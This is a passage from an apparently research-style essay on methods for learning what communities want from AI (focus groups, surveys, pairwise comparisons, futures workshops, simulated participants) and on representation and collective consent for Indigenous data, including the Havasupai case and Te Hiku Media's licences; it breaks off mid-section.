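| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The choice of conversations could have produced much of this pattern. They were about prejudice and stereotypes, which naturally led people to ask for impartiality. The researchers had left out the most toxic material to spare participants, who therefore had less reason to propose a rule against threats or abuse. Participants also did not mention long-term risks from AI, but nothing in the themes would have prompted them to.

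Participants may also have cared about human rights, despite the zero in that category. The researchers' definition of human rights includes freedom from discrimination, yet they classified a STELA rule against prejudice towards racial, ethnic, cultural or religious groups as impartiality. Claude's rules drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and participants may have been asking for much the same thing in different words.

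One comment suggests a value that pairwise comparison would struggle to capture. A Latina/o/x participant said it would be strange for a chatbot to bring up gun violence and a poor human rights record when asked about the United States, though it described other cultures that way. This judgement compares how the model treats two countries, so a rater who sees only two answers about one country cannot make it. The comment is a real example of the equal-treatment problem that Flanigan and Si describe, but nobody gave this participant pairwise comparisons to check whether they would have missed it.

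Developers have also changed their rules since STELA compared them with what its focus groups wanted. By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec included principles called "Uphold fairness", "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Avoid overstepping", which address much of what the focus groups wanted. When OpenAI compared the public's rankings of answers with those that GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the Model Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness and objectivity, and the rankings differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The same focus groups would therefore probably find less missing from OpenAI's written rules today.

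### What the Arctic workshops added to fieldwork

Researchers on the InfraNorth project claim more directly that a group method found something new, though they studied transport, not AI. Schweitzer and colleagues spent two and a half years preparing and doing fieldwork in several Arctic places, using interviews, observation and surveys. In 2023 they held scenario workshops in Churchill, a Canadian town of 870 people on Hudson Bay, and Kirkenes, a Norwegian port of about 3,500 near the Russian border. Each town had one workshop for the public and one for professionals, with 12 to 16 people at each.

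Participants discussed four futures for their town, each a story of about 200 words that a local artist had illustrated. The researchers had adapted existing global scenarios to the region and then to the town, using what they learned in the field. In Kirkenes, the futures included an iron and steel centre that displaces Sámi communities, a shipping hub between Europe and Asia, a nature reserve with strong Indigenous rights, and a town in decline with a large military presence. At the end, participants wrote about or drew their own ideal future.

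Participants in the Kirkenes workshops raised subjects that had not come up in the interviews. Some objected that the scenarios set nature conservation and the rights of reindeer-herding Sámi against industrial development, which they said made existing conflicts worse. Several argued that research and education could become an industry that would keep young people in the region. People also discussed whether the costs of greener technology would fall unfairly on the north.

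In Churchill, the workshops clarified a theme that had come up only occasionally in earlier interviews. Residents talked about their long experience of living with the natural environment and making a living from it through tourism. They also feared that a longer shipping season would disturb the polar bears and beluga whales that tourists come to see, though Schweitzer and colleagues do not present this fear as new.

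The objection about the Sámi could hardly have come up in the interviews, because it was a response to scenarios that the researchers wrote afterwards. It is still a good reason to show people drafts. A developer who writes a rule for balancing Indigenous rights against economic growth might hear the same complaint and realise that the rule assumes a conflict between the two.

The idea about research and education is better evidence that the workshops uncovered something new. But the people at the workshops were not necessarily the people the researchers had interviewed, and the scenarios covered the whole local economy, while the project's main subject was transport. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had also disrupted the town's plans, so residents may have had new things to say by 2023. The researchers who ran the workshops also decided what counted as new. Even if they were right,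 this is evidence only that workshops add something to interviews, not that either would add anything to a good survey.

### Studies that used two methods with the same people

No published study appears to have compared the values for AI that the same people express in an ethnographic interview or futures workshop with those they express in a survey or pairwise comparisons, though a few studies come close.

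In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, and they then answered all the migration questions from the country's main election study. The interviews revealed considerations that the questionnaire did not cover, and showed that people with similar attitudes thought about migration in very different ways. The researchers illustrate this with imagined people who give the same anti-immigration answers, one because she can't find a flat and another because she absorbed the view from her family.

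The interview and the questionnaire covered the same subject with the same people, so this is a much fairer test than STELA or the Arctic workshops. But an open conversation will almost always produce a wider range of ideas than a fixed list of answers. We would have learned more if the participants had also written a paragraph on the subject, because that would show whether the interview's follow-up questions added anything. Everyone also did the interview first, so it may have influenced their questionnaire answers.

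In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked 1,376 people to divide 100 points among six options for energy policy, and 876 of them explained at least one choice, giving 3,229 explanations. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, looked for conflicts between people's choices and their explanations. For example, someone might back an option that seems to reflect concern for sustainability, but mention only that it saves money. The estimates of people's values came closer to those of human evaluators when the researchers gave the written reasons priority in such conflicts. The evaluators could also be wrong, and the surest way to resolve a conflict is to ask the person.

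In a study of AI, Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria people had given could predict their choices. They had 982 people, including 685 from the original study, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore partly predict people's choices but can't replace them.

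The scores combine many people's ratings, so a person's disagreement with the crowd counts as a failed prediction even if their choices match their own criteria perfectly. The remaining 40% therefore doesn't measure hidden values. Participants also had little chance to bring up unexpected subjects, because the researchers based the prompts on principles in the Model Spec.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) combined interviews about who should receive a donated kidney with pairwise choices by the same people, but each person made only three choices, too few to work out what any one person's choices imply. The paper also cites research which found that people express different preferences when they choose between two profiles than when they fill in a missing detail to make the profiles equally good, so changing the answer format can change the result even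 without an interview.

### What surveys and comparisons find that interviews miss

Surveys can show how common a view is and which groups hold it. In its survey of Americans, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. On most questions, answers differed little by party, region or education. A researcher who interviewed ten Republicans and ten Democrats would hear plenty of disagreement and could easily mistake it for a party divide.

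PRISM has enough open-text answers to look for such patterns in them too. In an exploratory analysis, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and that men were about 12 points less likely to ask for a helpful or friendly AI. STELA had 44 participants, too few to distinguish differences of this size from chance.

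Surveys can also reveal dissent that people keep from their neighbours. In the invented fishing village, a girl who dreads afternoons in her aunt's kitchen probably wouldn't say so at a workshop with her aunt there, but she might tick a box on an anonymous form. Face-to-face surveys, such as the World Values Survey, offer less privacy. *MimiTalk* (2025) compared AI-led with human-led interviews and found that people spoke more frankly to the AI about sensitive subjects such as academic integrity, while the human interviews captured more emotional depth.

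Comparisons are particularly good at showing what people would give up. In an interview, someone can ask for a chatbot that is both warm and accurate without having to choose between the two. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research that found that making models warmer also made them less accurate. A developer who has to sacrifice some warmth or accuracy needs to know how much loss people would tolerate, and a series of well-designed choices can measure that.

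*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asked people to compare the overall outcomes of allocating donor hearts, instead of deciding which patient should get a heart. About 40 comparisons were enough to predict a person's further choices accurately. Participants also explained their choices in writing, but language models that used these explanations predicted no better. The researchers then designed an allocation policy around the measured preferences. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, while current American policy achieved 66%.

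The test favoured comparisons because the researchers were trying to predict people's answers to further comparisons. A value that people can't express through comparisons could not have improved those predictions, however clearly they explained it. But when everyone knows which interests are at stake and the only question is how to balance them, a two-hour interview would probably add little. Asking about overall outcomes may also let people express some values that don't show up in choices about single cases, such as a wish to spread the benefits more evenly.

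People's choices can also differ from what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most errors. Interviews would have shown how much people care about truth, but not that they sometimes fail to recognise it.

### A trial that could settle the question

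To find out what each method contributes, researchers could randomly assign people from the same community to different methods and ask all of them about the same subject. How a chatbot should talk to someone who has just lost a relative would be a good choice, because customs differ and most adults have some experience of it. The trial could recruit 480 people in each of several countries and divide them equally among four arms:

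- Forty pairwise comparisons and a short value survey. The comparisons would use deliberately varied answers and let people say that they can't decide, which reduced the number of questions needed in Flanigan and Si's simulations.
- Twenty minutes of writing in response to open questions.
- A two-hour Ethnographic Futures Research interview.
- A one-day futures workshop, with ten groups of twelve.

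Two weeks later, and again after three months, everyone would privately complete the comparisons and survey from the first arm. Researchers could then compare two kinds of evidence from the same people, and see whether workshop participants gave different answers in private than in the group. The first arm would show how much people's answers change without interviews or discussions.

To judge what is new, research assistants would rewrite the findings from every arm as single sentences of similar length, such as "the chatbot should not mention God unless the user does". They would mix in sentences that a language model wrote without information from the participants. A panel of community members and people who write model rules would then mark which sentences mean the same thing and which ones current rules already cover. The panel must not know where any sentence came from, because an ordinary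 idea can sound profound when it is attributed to an elder. Longer conversations produce more sentences, so the researchers should compare equal numbers of sentences from each arm and also report new findings per hour of participants' time.

A new sentence may still be one person's eccentric idea, or something the assistant invented when summarising the transcript. A fresh, representative sample from the community should therefore rate all the sentences in private. Participants could also check the results. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people judged how well unlabelled answers and value profiles matched their own. In a similar test, each interviewee in the trial would see three summaries, one of their values based on the interview, one based on their comparisons and one of a neighbour's values, and would pick the one that sounded most like them.

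The results would separate the four meanings of "miss". If only the interviews produced a sentence and the fresh sample widely endorsed it, the other methods probably had no question about it. If people who endorsed a sentence made the same choices as people who rejected it, even when the answers on offer differed in the relevant way, the format had failed to capture the value. If a value showed up in individual comparisons but not in the fitted reward model, averaging had removed it. If people's private answers changed more after an interview or workshop than in the first arm, and the difference lasted three months, they had probably formed a new view.

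The trial could also show that interviews aren't worth the cost. If twenty minutes of writing produced nearly all the new sentences that other people endorsed, a developer should use open questions instead. The trial could not test long fieldwork in the same way, because an anthropologist who spends a year in a community lives among everyone there, so researchers can't randomly assign individuals to fieldwork. They would need to compare whole communities.

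### Matching the method to the question

Until someone runs such a trial, developers can choose a method according to what they need to find out.

| Method | Questions it can answer | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these answers do people choose? How much of one thing would they give up for another? | Wishes that no answer on offer reflects, and some views about fairness across cases |
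| Value survey | How common is a view, and among whom? Has it changed? | What people meant by their answers, and what they would want in a particular case |
| Short open-text question | What comes to mind first? Do people mean different things by the same word? | Whatever people take for granted or would mention only if somebody asked |
| AI-led interview | What reasons do large numbers of people give? | What people do, as opposed to what they say |
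| Ethnographic Futures Research interview | What kind of life does someone want, fear and expect, and where does AI belong in it? | How many others agree |
| Long fieldwork | Do people live by the values they describe? What categories do they use themselves? | Opinions on plans that nobody discusses from day to day |
| Futures workshop | Where do people's hopes conflict, and what can they accept after hearing one another? | Dissent that people keep private |
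| Scenario workshop, or focus group on sample answers | What is wrong with these drafts? | Subjects that the drafts don't touch on |

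## Choosing participants and deciding who may speak for a community

In the invented fishing village, a student from the city wanted the words of a burial song for an essay, and the grandmother said the decision to share them wasn't hers alone. The grandmother could describe the life she wanted, but she couldn't give permission for the whole village. One interview also couldn't show how many of her neighbours agreed with her.

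Participants can represent a community in three ways. Representation is statistical if the sample resembles the population, so that a view held by a third of the people appears in about a third of the answers. It is perspectival if at least one participant voices each relevant viewpoint, however few people hold it. It is mandated if the community has authorised someone to speak or decide for it, for example through an election or a customary office. Each method of choosing participants is better at one kind of representation than at the others, and people can easily mistake which kind it provides.

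| Method | What it can provide | What a developer might mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Random national survey | Statistical representation | A mandate ("the public approved this rule") |
| Comparisons by paid online raters | The preferences of people who use that website | Statistical representation of their countries |
| Long interviews | A range of viewpoints | Statistical representation ("people there want this") |
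| Futures workshop | A range of viewpoints, and what one group can accept | A mandate ("the community agreed") |
| Meeting with a recognised council | A mandate, within the council's powers | Every viewpoint in the community |

Participants can also be unsure whom they represent. In the scenario workshops on urban living that Barendregt and colleagues reviewed, organisers sorted people into roles such as resident and business person. Nearly all of them lived locally and many also worked for local firms, and some worried that they were representing the wrong group, although no group had authorised them to represent it.

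### What a sample is likely to miss

Suppose a people makes up 0.1% of a country's population. A random sample of 1,500 will include 1.5 of them on average, and the probability that it includes none is 0.999^1,500, or about 22%. Researchers would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of reaching even one, and one person couldn't show how members of that people disagree with each other. A sample of 52,000 would include about 52 of them, so an estimate of the share who hold a given view would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points.

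If a share p of a group holds a view, the probability that at least one of n interviewees holds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With twelve interviews, that is 93% for a view held by 20% of the group, but only 46% for a view held by 5%. Reaching 95% for the less common view would take 59 interviews. People also don't mention everything they think. If only half of those who hold the 5% view would bring it up, the chance of hearing it in twelve interviews falls to 26%.

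These figures assume that researchers choose each person at random and independently of the others. Recruitment through a local partner breaks this assumption, because partners introduce people they know. If the twelve interviewees come from four households whose members all think alike, the interviews provide only as many independent views as four would. The chance of hearing a view held by 20% of people drops from 93% to 59%, and the chance for a view held by 5% drops from 46% to 19%. If the partner knows nobody who holds the view, interviewing more of the partner's contacts won't uncover it.

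A partner can also help researchers hear dissent by introducing someone who is known to disagree. Researchers who want a full range of viewpoints should look for dissenters on purpose, for instance by asking each interviewee who in the village would object to what they just said. Because this method seeks out dissenters, researchers can't use the share of interviewees who object to estimate the share of villagers who do.

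### Who took part in the existing studies

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and almost half lived in the United States (25.7%) or the United Kingdom (22.7%). Kirk and colleagues report that 64.6% were white and most had a university degree. Eight of the 1,500 were Indigenous, 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, because every eligible African worker on the recruitment website lived there. PRISM's results for "Africa" therefore come mostly from English-speaking South Africans who do online studies.

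Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew small groups from the British and American samples, used each group's average ratings to pick one model for everybody, and estimated how well that model suited other people. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited people badly. In the American data, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 people of both sexes. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but non-white people were worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

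Anthropic's interviews reached far more countries, but only people with a Claude account. About 23,000 of the 80,508 participants lived in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic's survey of the American public suggests how leaving out non-users affects the results. Anthropic (2026) found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI. The gap was similar for worries about becoming unable to think without AI (46% and 62%). Views on regulation barely differed, with 74% of the heaviest users and 71% of all respondents wanting the government involved. Interviews with users are therefore more likely to mislead a developer about people's fears than about their views on regulation, at least in the United States. The survey was online, so both studies leave out people without internet access.

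National quotas fix some of these problems but can hide others. Zhang and colleagues matched their five national samples to the population on age, gender, education and region, but they matched on race only in the United States. An Indian sample could meet all these targets and still contain too few Muslims, or too few Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. Indian participants also had to answer in Hindi or English, which excluded Tamil speakers who read neither. Agarwal and colleagues used only 100 respondents per country. A minority that makes up 1% of a country would be missing from about 37% of random samples of that size, and matching the sample on sex, age and education would do little to prevent this.

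### Why a country is a poor stand-in for a culture

Researchers sample by country because censuses, survey programmes and recruitment websites organise people that way, and so do the laws a chatbot has to follow. But most countries contain many peoples, and some peoples, such as the Sámi in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, live across national borders. People within each of the five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed also differed widely in what they wanted from a chatbot.

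Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators which answer was more typical of their country, partly because they couldn't recruit a nationally representative group at that scale. They cite social scientists who treat a culture as the central tendency of a whole population, from which any individual may deviate. That is reasonable for comparing Norway with Japan. But it would count a Sámi herder's values as a deviation from Norway's, when they may be close to the centre of a different culture, and a model trained to match Norway would learn not to reflect them.

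Ethnic categories have a similar problem. Kirk and colleagues let people describe their ethnicity in their own words and got 264 different descriptions, which they had to sort into eight broad groups for analysis. Barendregt and colleagues warn that recruiting people under a label can also confine them to it. A young Māori nurse invited to speak for "youth" may never mention what she has seen on the ward.

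Researchers could instead start from the practice that a rule would affect. For a rule about how a chatbot should talk to the bereaved, they could look for people with different mourning customs, such as burying the dead within a day or waiting weeks, and speaking to the dead or avoiding their names. Some of these groups would span several countries, and neighbours might belong to different ones. The developer would still need a survey afterwards to find out how common each practice is.

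### Disagreement inside a community

Barendregt and colleagues found that organisers of futures projects paid more attention to participants' jobs and ages than to gender, race or class. Of the 85 projects, 20 included young people and 18 specified that women took part, but only one described women as marginalised. That project's organisers balanced the sexes because men often monopolise politics. Fifteen accounts didn't explain how the organisers chose participants.

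In the fishing village, the elders know the songs, but the girls will live longest with whatever the AI does. The village's ideal also depends on the work of aunts, who cook, teach and receive visitors. They might describe a different future if the facilitator spoke to them without their husbands or mothers-in-law present. Separate sessions for young people and for women would help, but the girls would still disagree among themselves if one wanted recordings of the songs and another wanted her aunt to teach her.

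Researchers can easily leave out people who have moved away from a community. A granddaughter in the city may depend on recordings because she can't get to her aunt's kitchen, while her cousins at home may think she gave up her say when she left. Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit only people who still lived in the country of their birth, to avoid a sample full of expatriates. About 12% of participants had moved anyway, including all 19 of those born in Nigeria and all nine born in India. They can't stand in for people living in Nigeria or India, but they are a small sample of emigrants, whose views also matter. Researchers can't decide who belongs to the village, but they can ask both those who left and those who stayed, and report whom each group counts as a member.

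A village council may have a mandate, but some families may never have accepted its authority, and others may have no seat on it. Its decision can settle what the village permits without showing what everyone wants. Formal authority over data, such as that of a tribe or a Māori iwi, is a matter of consent. Developers who speak only to the council should describe the result as the council's position. If they also hear from people outside the council, they need to protect those people, because neighbours in a small place can recognise who gave an anonymous quotation.

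Local partners are also gatekeepers. In Ocean View, the youth arts organisation gave the researchers access and trust that they could not have built in three Saturdays, but residents who had fallen out with it or had no interest in the arts were less likely to hear about the workshops. Using two partners whose members don't overlap, along with an open invitation, would reduce this risk. Researchers are gatekeepers too. Barendregt and colleagues found that organisers, often academics or civil servants, usually kept the power to set the agenda and decide who came.

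### Payment, language and repeated requests

Zhang and colleagues set their annotators' pay according to country and education. The reason employers often pay more for qualifications doesn't apply here, because the annotators were stating their own preferences, and a graduate's preferences aren't better evidence of what people want. Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators $8 an hour, less than a third of Zhang and colleagues' lowest rate. In futures workshops, members of the public often take part as volunteers alongside professionals who attend as part of their jobs. Low pay favours people with time to spare, while a very high fee in a poor village can make participation hard to refuse. A flat rate, agreed with local people beforehand, that covers lost wages, travel and childcare seems a sensible compromise.

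Equipment and language requirements exclude people before payment becomes an issue. PRISM required fluent English and a laptop or desktop computer, so nobody could take part by phone. Anthropic's interviewer worked in 70 languages, a large improvement for people who can read and type in one of them. The interpreter in a spoken interview chooses between "teach" and "give" when translating what the grandmother says about a song. Researchers should keep her original words with the translation so that another speaker of her language can check it.

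Repeated studies also burden small groups more than large ones. Suppose ten AI companies each want twelve interviews and a 24-person workshop with a community that has 500 adults. They would need 360 participants, or 72% of the adults if nobody took part twice. In practice, the same few willing people would probably fill most of the places, and their views would be treated as everybody's. Barendregt and colleagues cite research on "participation fatigue", in which repeated requests wear people out. If the community agrees, companies could share one well-run study instead of commissioning ten.

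### Language models as stand-ins for participants

A cheaper option is to have a language model answer as members of the group would. Some evidence supports this. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes early work by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave models short social backgrounds and reproduced the spread of survey answers in several groups. If this also worked for small communities, researchers would not have to burden their members with questions.

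Simulating participants with language models works worst where a developer most needs it. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared the answers of 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with those of models told to answer as members of the same groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, includes their study, which found that models can misportray groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. A developer who interviewed twelve simulated villagers might hear the same opinion from all of them and mistake it for a consensus among the real villagers.

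Adding detail to the prompt may not solve this. According to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), models given an identity with several parts can handle only one or two at once. If the prompt describes an elderly, devout, university-educated woman who has emigrated, the answer may reflect little more than her age and religion. But disagreements within a community often depend on combinations of traits. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five distortions in models that imitate particular individuals, so basing the simulation on a real person doesn't remove the problem.

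A simulation can also match the average answer and still be wrong about what would change people's minds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about social science experiments, and it applies equally to interviews. A model could reproduce the village's survey answers perfectly and still guess wrongly what the grandmother would want the AI to do if the aunt had died. The choice of model also matters. *UnexpectedParrots* cites a study in which different models given the same instructions produced significantly different response patterns.

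Models can get even simple sorting tasks wrong. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo group people's descriptions of their ethnicity, it classified someone who had written "american" as white. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the studies from 2026 suggest that the flattening persists.

The strongest argument for simulation is that it can test questions before people answer them. *UnexpectedParrots* uses simulated respondents this way. The researchers read the model's reasoning to see whether respondents from different backgrounds would understand a question in the same way. If one simulated respondent takes "Should AI teach the songs?" to mean playing a recording and another takes it to mean judging whether a child is ready, the researchers can reword the question before asking people. This can reveal some ambiguities, but finding none doesn't prove that the question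 is clear, because the model may not know the local meaning of a word.

A model could also suggest viewpoints for researchers to look for, as long as they then find a person who holds them. It can't give anyone permission to speak for a community, because a simulated elder has no authority to grant it. Researchers should also check that participants aren't having a chatbot write their answers. Kirk and colleagues discouraged this, and the precaution matters more now that so many people use chatbots.

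### Are people entitled to shape AI values?

Even a perfect sample would not show that a company must act on what participants say. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide an AI's values, with "epistocratic" ones, in which experts on ethics decide. They point out that training on people's comparisons of answers, or on a constitution, is compatible with both. These techniques put values into a model, but somebody still has to choose the values. Rating answers gave PRISM's participants no power over any model.

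One argument for democracy is that it produces better decisions. People often know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may have biases that disadvantage other groups. But people sometimes vote against their own interests. Defenders of democracy also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns votes between a right and a wrong option. If each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in the group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

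Steingrüber and Baum doubt that real voters meet these conditions, since people influence one another. Experts could also vote among themselves and benefit from the same theorem. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, but many people want a democratic process because they are unsure whether there is one.

A different argument is that people are entitled to a say even if it doesn't improve the decision. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove which are correct, so a company can't justify imposing its own by showing that they are right. Steingrüber and Baum discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They think the most promising objection to it is that its developer coerces the user. They also think a democratic decision might make that coercion legitimate.

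Whether it is coercion depends on the alternatives. A user who can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher is no more coerced than by a supermarket that sells only vegan food, but users may be coerced if everyone has to shop through that one assistant. Experts could therefore avoid the objection by ensuring people can choose among AIs with different values. They might also justify their choices by a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be right and choosing the option with the best weighted score.

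Under a democratic procedure, someone still has to decide who may vote and how, and the people affected could reasonably reject those rules too. If the procedure instead requires everyone to agree, they may agree on so little that it barely constrains the AI, and whoever fills in the rest will again be imposing their values.

The freedom to switch is a good answer for a user with real alternatives, but there may be fewer alternatives than the number of chatbots suggests. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had much the same values in English, and someone who speaks a small language may find only one model that understands it. Switching also doesn't help people who don't use chatbots. The aunt in the fishing village may never use one, but she will lose her pupils if a chatbot teaches every child the burial songs. Nobody has coerced her, so her claim to a say has to rest on how the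 AI affects a practice she helps to maintain. Her claim seems strong for the burial songs and much weaker for how a chatbot formats a spreadsheet.

Americans don't clearly favour elected government over experts. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, while 20% trusted the federal government. But people can trust experts' advice without wanting them to rule, and 71% still wanted the government involved.

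Steingrüber and Baum conclude that either approach alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all have the same values. They divide the work into identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a decision. For example, the public could identify reasons and experts could add any that were missing. To identify the reasons that matter for the burial songs, the developer would need to hear from the girl, the aunt and the granddaughter in the city, however few people share their views. To judge how widely villagers share each concern, it would need a proper sample. A company would still need permission to record the songs from whoever in the village has the right to decide, however many people it had interviewed or surveyed.

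## Obtaining consent from individuals and from Indigenous peoples

Before an interview, researchers usually obtain individual informed consent by explaining the study and asking the person to sign a form. This works well when people talk only about themselves. But when the grandmother in the invented fishing village describes a good life there, she also describes the aunt's kitchen, the order in which girls learn the burial songs, and perhaps a line from one of them. Her neighbours share that knowledge but haven't signed a consent form. Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist quoted in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), says that information about a family or tribe is "inherently collective" because many people hold it at any one time.

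The consent form also can't list every later use. Researchers who recorded the interview to study hopes for AI could turn it into a test or training data, or pass it to a company whose product doesn't exist yet. If a developer trains a model on it, the grandmother can't easily withdraw it. Each training example slightly changes many of the numbers that make up the model, and other examples change the same numbers, so nobody can find her interview in the model and delete it.

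If the villagers were an Indigenous people with their own council, researchers would need collective consent as well as the grandmother's. Collective consent is permission that the people gives through its own authorities.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live in and around the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Many of them had diabetes, and from 1990 researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe to look for a genetic cause. Donors understood that the research was about diabetes, but the form they signed allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

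Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out at a university lecture in 2003, and the tribe sued the following year. The geneticist in charge said people had agreed to wider genetic research. In 2010 the university's governing board settled the case, paying $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, returning the remaining blood and promising other assistance. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers on the dispute as evidence that research can harm Indigenous peoples.

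The case was settled, so no court decided whether the consent was valid. The form arguably covered research on schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covered research on migration. The migration research also affected people who had never given blood, because it contradicted the tribe's account that its people originated in the canyon. No donor could have agreed to that research on the whole tribe's behalf. A form that allows researchers to use an interview "to improve AI" would lead to the same dispute.

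### Standards for collective consent

The most widely cited standard is free, prior and informed consent, from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). The people asked must be able to say no. Their consent is free if nobody pressures them to agree, prior if researchers ask before the work begins and give them time to decide, and informed if they know the purpose, the risks and who will benefit.

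Article 31 of the Declaration gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge and oral traditions. It doesn't mention consent, but Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural and spiritual property taken without consent. Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024), a Māori research centre, notes that the Declaration supports these rights without creating a direct way to enforce them.

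Other standards apply the idea to data.

| Standard | Who it is for | What it requires | What it would mean for a recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCAP | First Nations in Canada | Ownership, control, access and possession: a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls its collection and use, can see it wherever it is, and physically holds it | A researcher who keeps the only copy breaks the rule on possession, even with permission to record |
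| CARE principles | Indigenous peoples generally | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics | Permission isn't enough if the village gains nothing |
| SODA principles | The Sámi | Sámi ownership of data and access to it | A Norwegian university's approval can't replace Sámi approval |
| Māori data governance model | Māori, in dealings with New Zealand's public agencies | Māori authority over eight areas, including collection, protection, access, reuse and classification | Māori decide again whenever someone proposes a new use |

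The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published CARE in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Following FAIR makes it easier for other people to find and reuse a transcript by computer, and CARE adds the question of whether they should. The two are compatible because, as Brown and colleagues note, FAIR requires clear conditions of access but not open data.

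Researchers can't apply one standard to everybody. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit partners in Arctic Canada on a system for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. They followed two sets of Inuit research guidelines as well as OCAP and CARE, and obtained both their university's ethics approval and a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute.

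AI makes it harder to meet the "informed" condition, since nobody can name every later use. One answer is to keep asking for consent. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, recommends "free, prior, informed and continued consent", including a fresh decision before anyone deploys or distributes a model. Another answer is stronger governance. Wintec's *Data sovereignty* includes the principles of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, which require stronger governance where consent is less clearly defined. In the village, a committee that could veto each new use would make up for what the form left open. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, proposes a stricter version of the network's principles, in which Māori data is only on loan and Māori can ask for the removal of data that conflicts with their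 customs.

### How Te Hiku Media gathered speech

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station and technology developer in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It began in 1990, and five iwi (tribes) own it collectively. It has built up an archive of native speakers, including elders whose Māori was little influenced by English. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a meeting in May 2013 where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions, which confirmed the station's purpose and began its move into digital technology. About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so an online archive could reach many more of them.

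According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the local tribes also gave the station permission to digitise the archive. The station's leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, did not want to upload the recordings to YouTube or Facebook, whose terms would have let the companies reuse them, so Te Hiku built its own platform.

To transcribe the archive by computer, Te Hiku needed recordings matched with written text. Few people could transcribe fast, fluent Māori, but many learners could read it aloud. In 2018 Te Hiku wrote sentences that covered the sounds of the language and offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. Canoe-racing teams and performing arts groups joined in. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. The first speech recognition model trained on them was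 86% accurate, and by 2024 Te Hiku's transcription tool had reached 92%.

Te Mihinga Komene, a teacher who recorded 4,000 phrases, recalls that Te Hiku promised to look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardians, and told contributors "you still own your audio". Contributors also knew what they were handing over, because they could see the sentences they were recording.

Collective consent is less clear. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that the speakers came from across New Zealand, whereas Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes. Its guardianship of a southern speaker's voice seems to rest on that speaker's trust rather than on a decision by the speaker's tribe. This may be enough for recording someone reading prepared sentences, but it would be a weaker basis for recording someone describing how their tribe buries its dead.

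### The kaitiakitanga licence, clause by clause

Kaitiakitanga means guardianship, and Te Hiku uses the word for a family of licences that cover its different tools. The Papa Reo licence covers the interface through which other people's software can use Te Hiku's language tools, Kaituhi is a transcription service, and Rongo is a pronunciation app. The main clauses work as follows:

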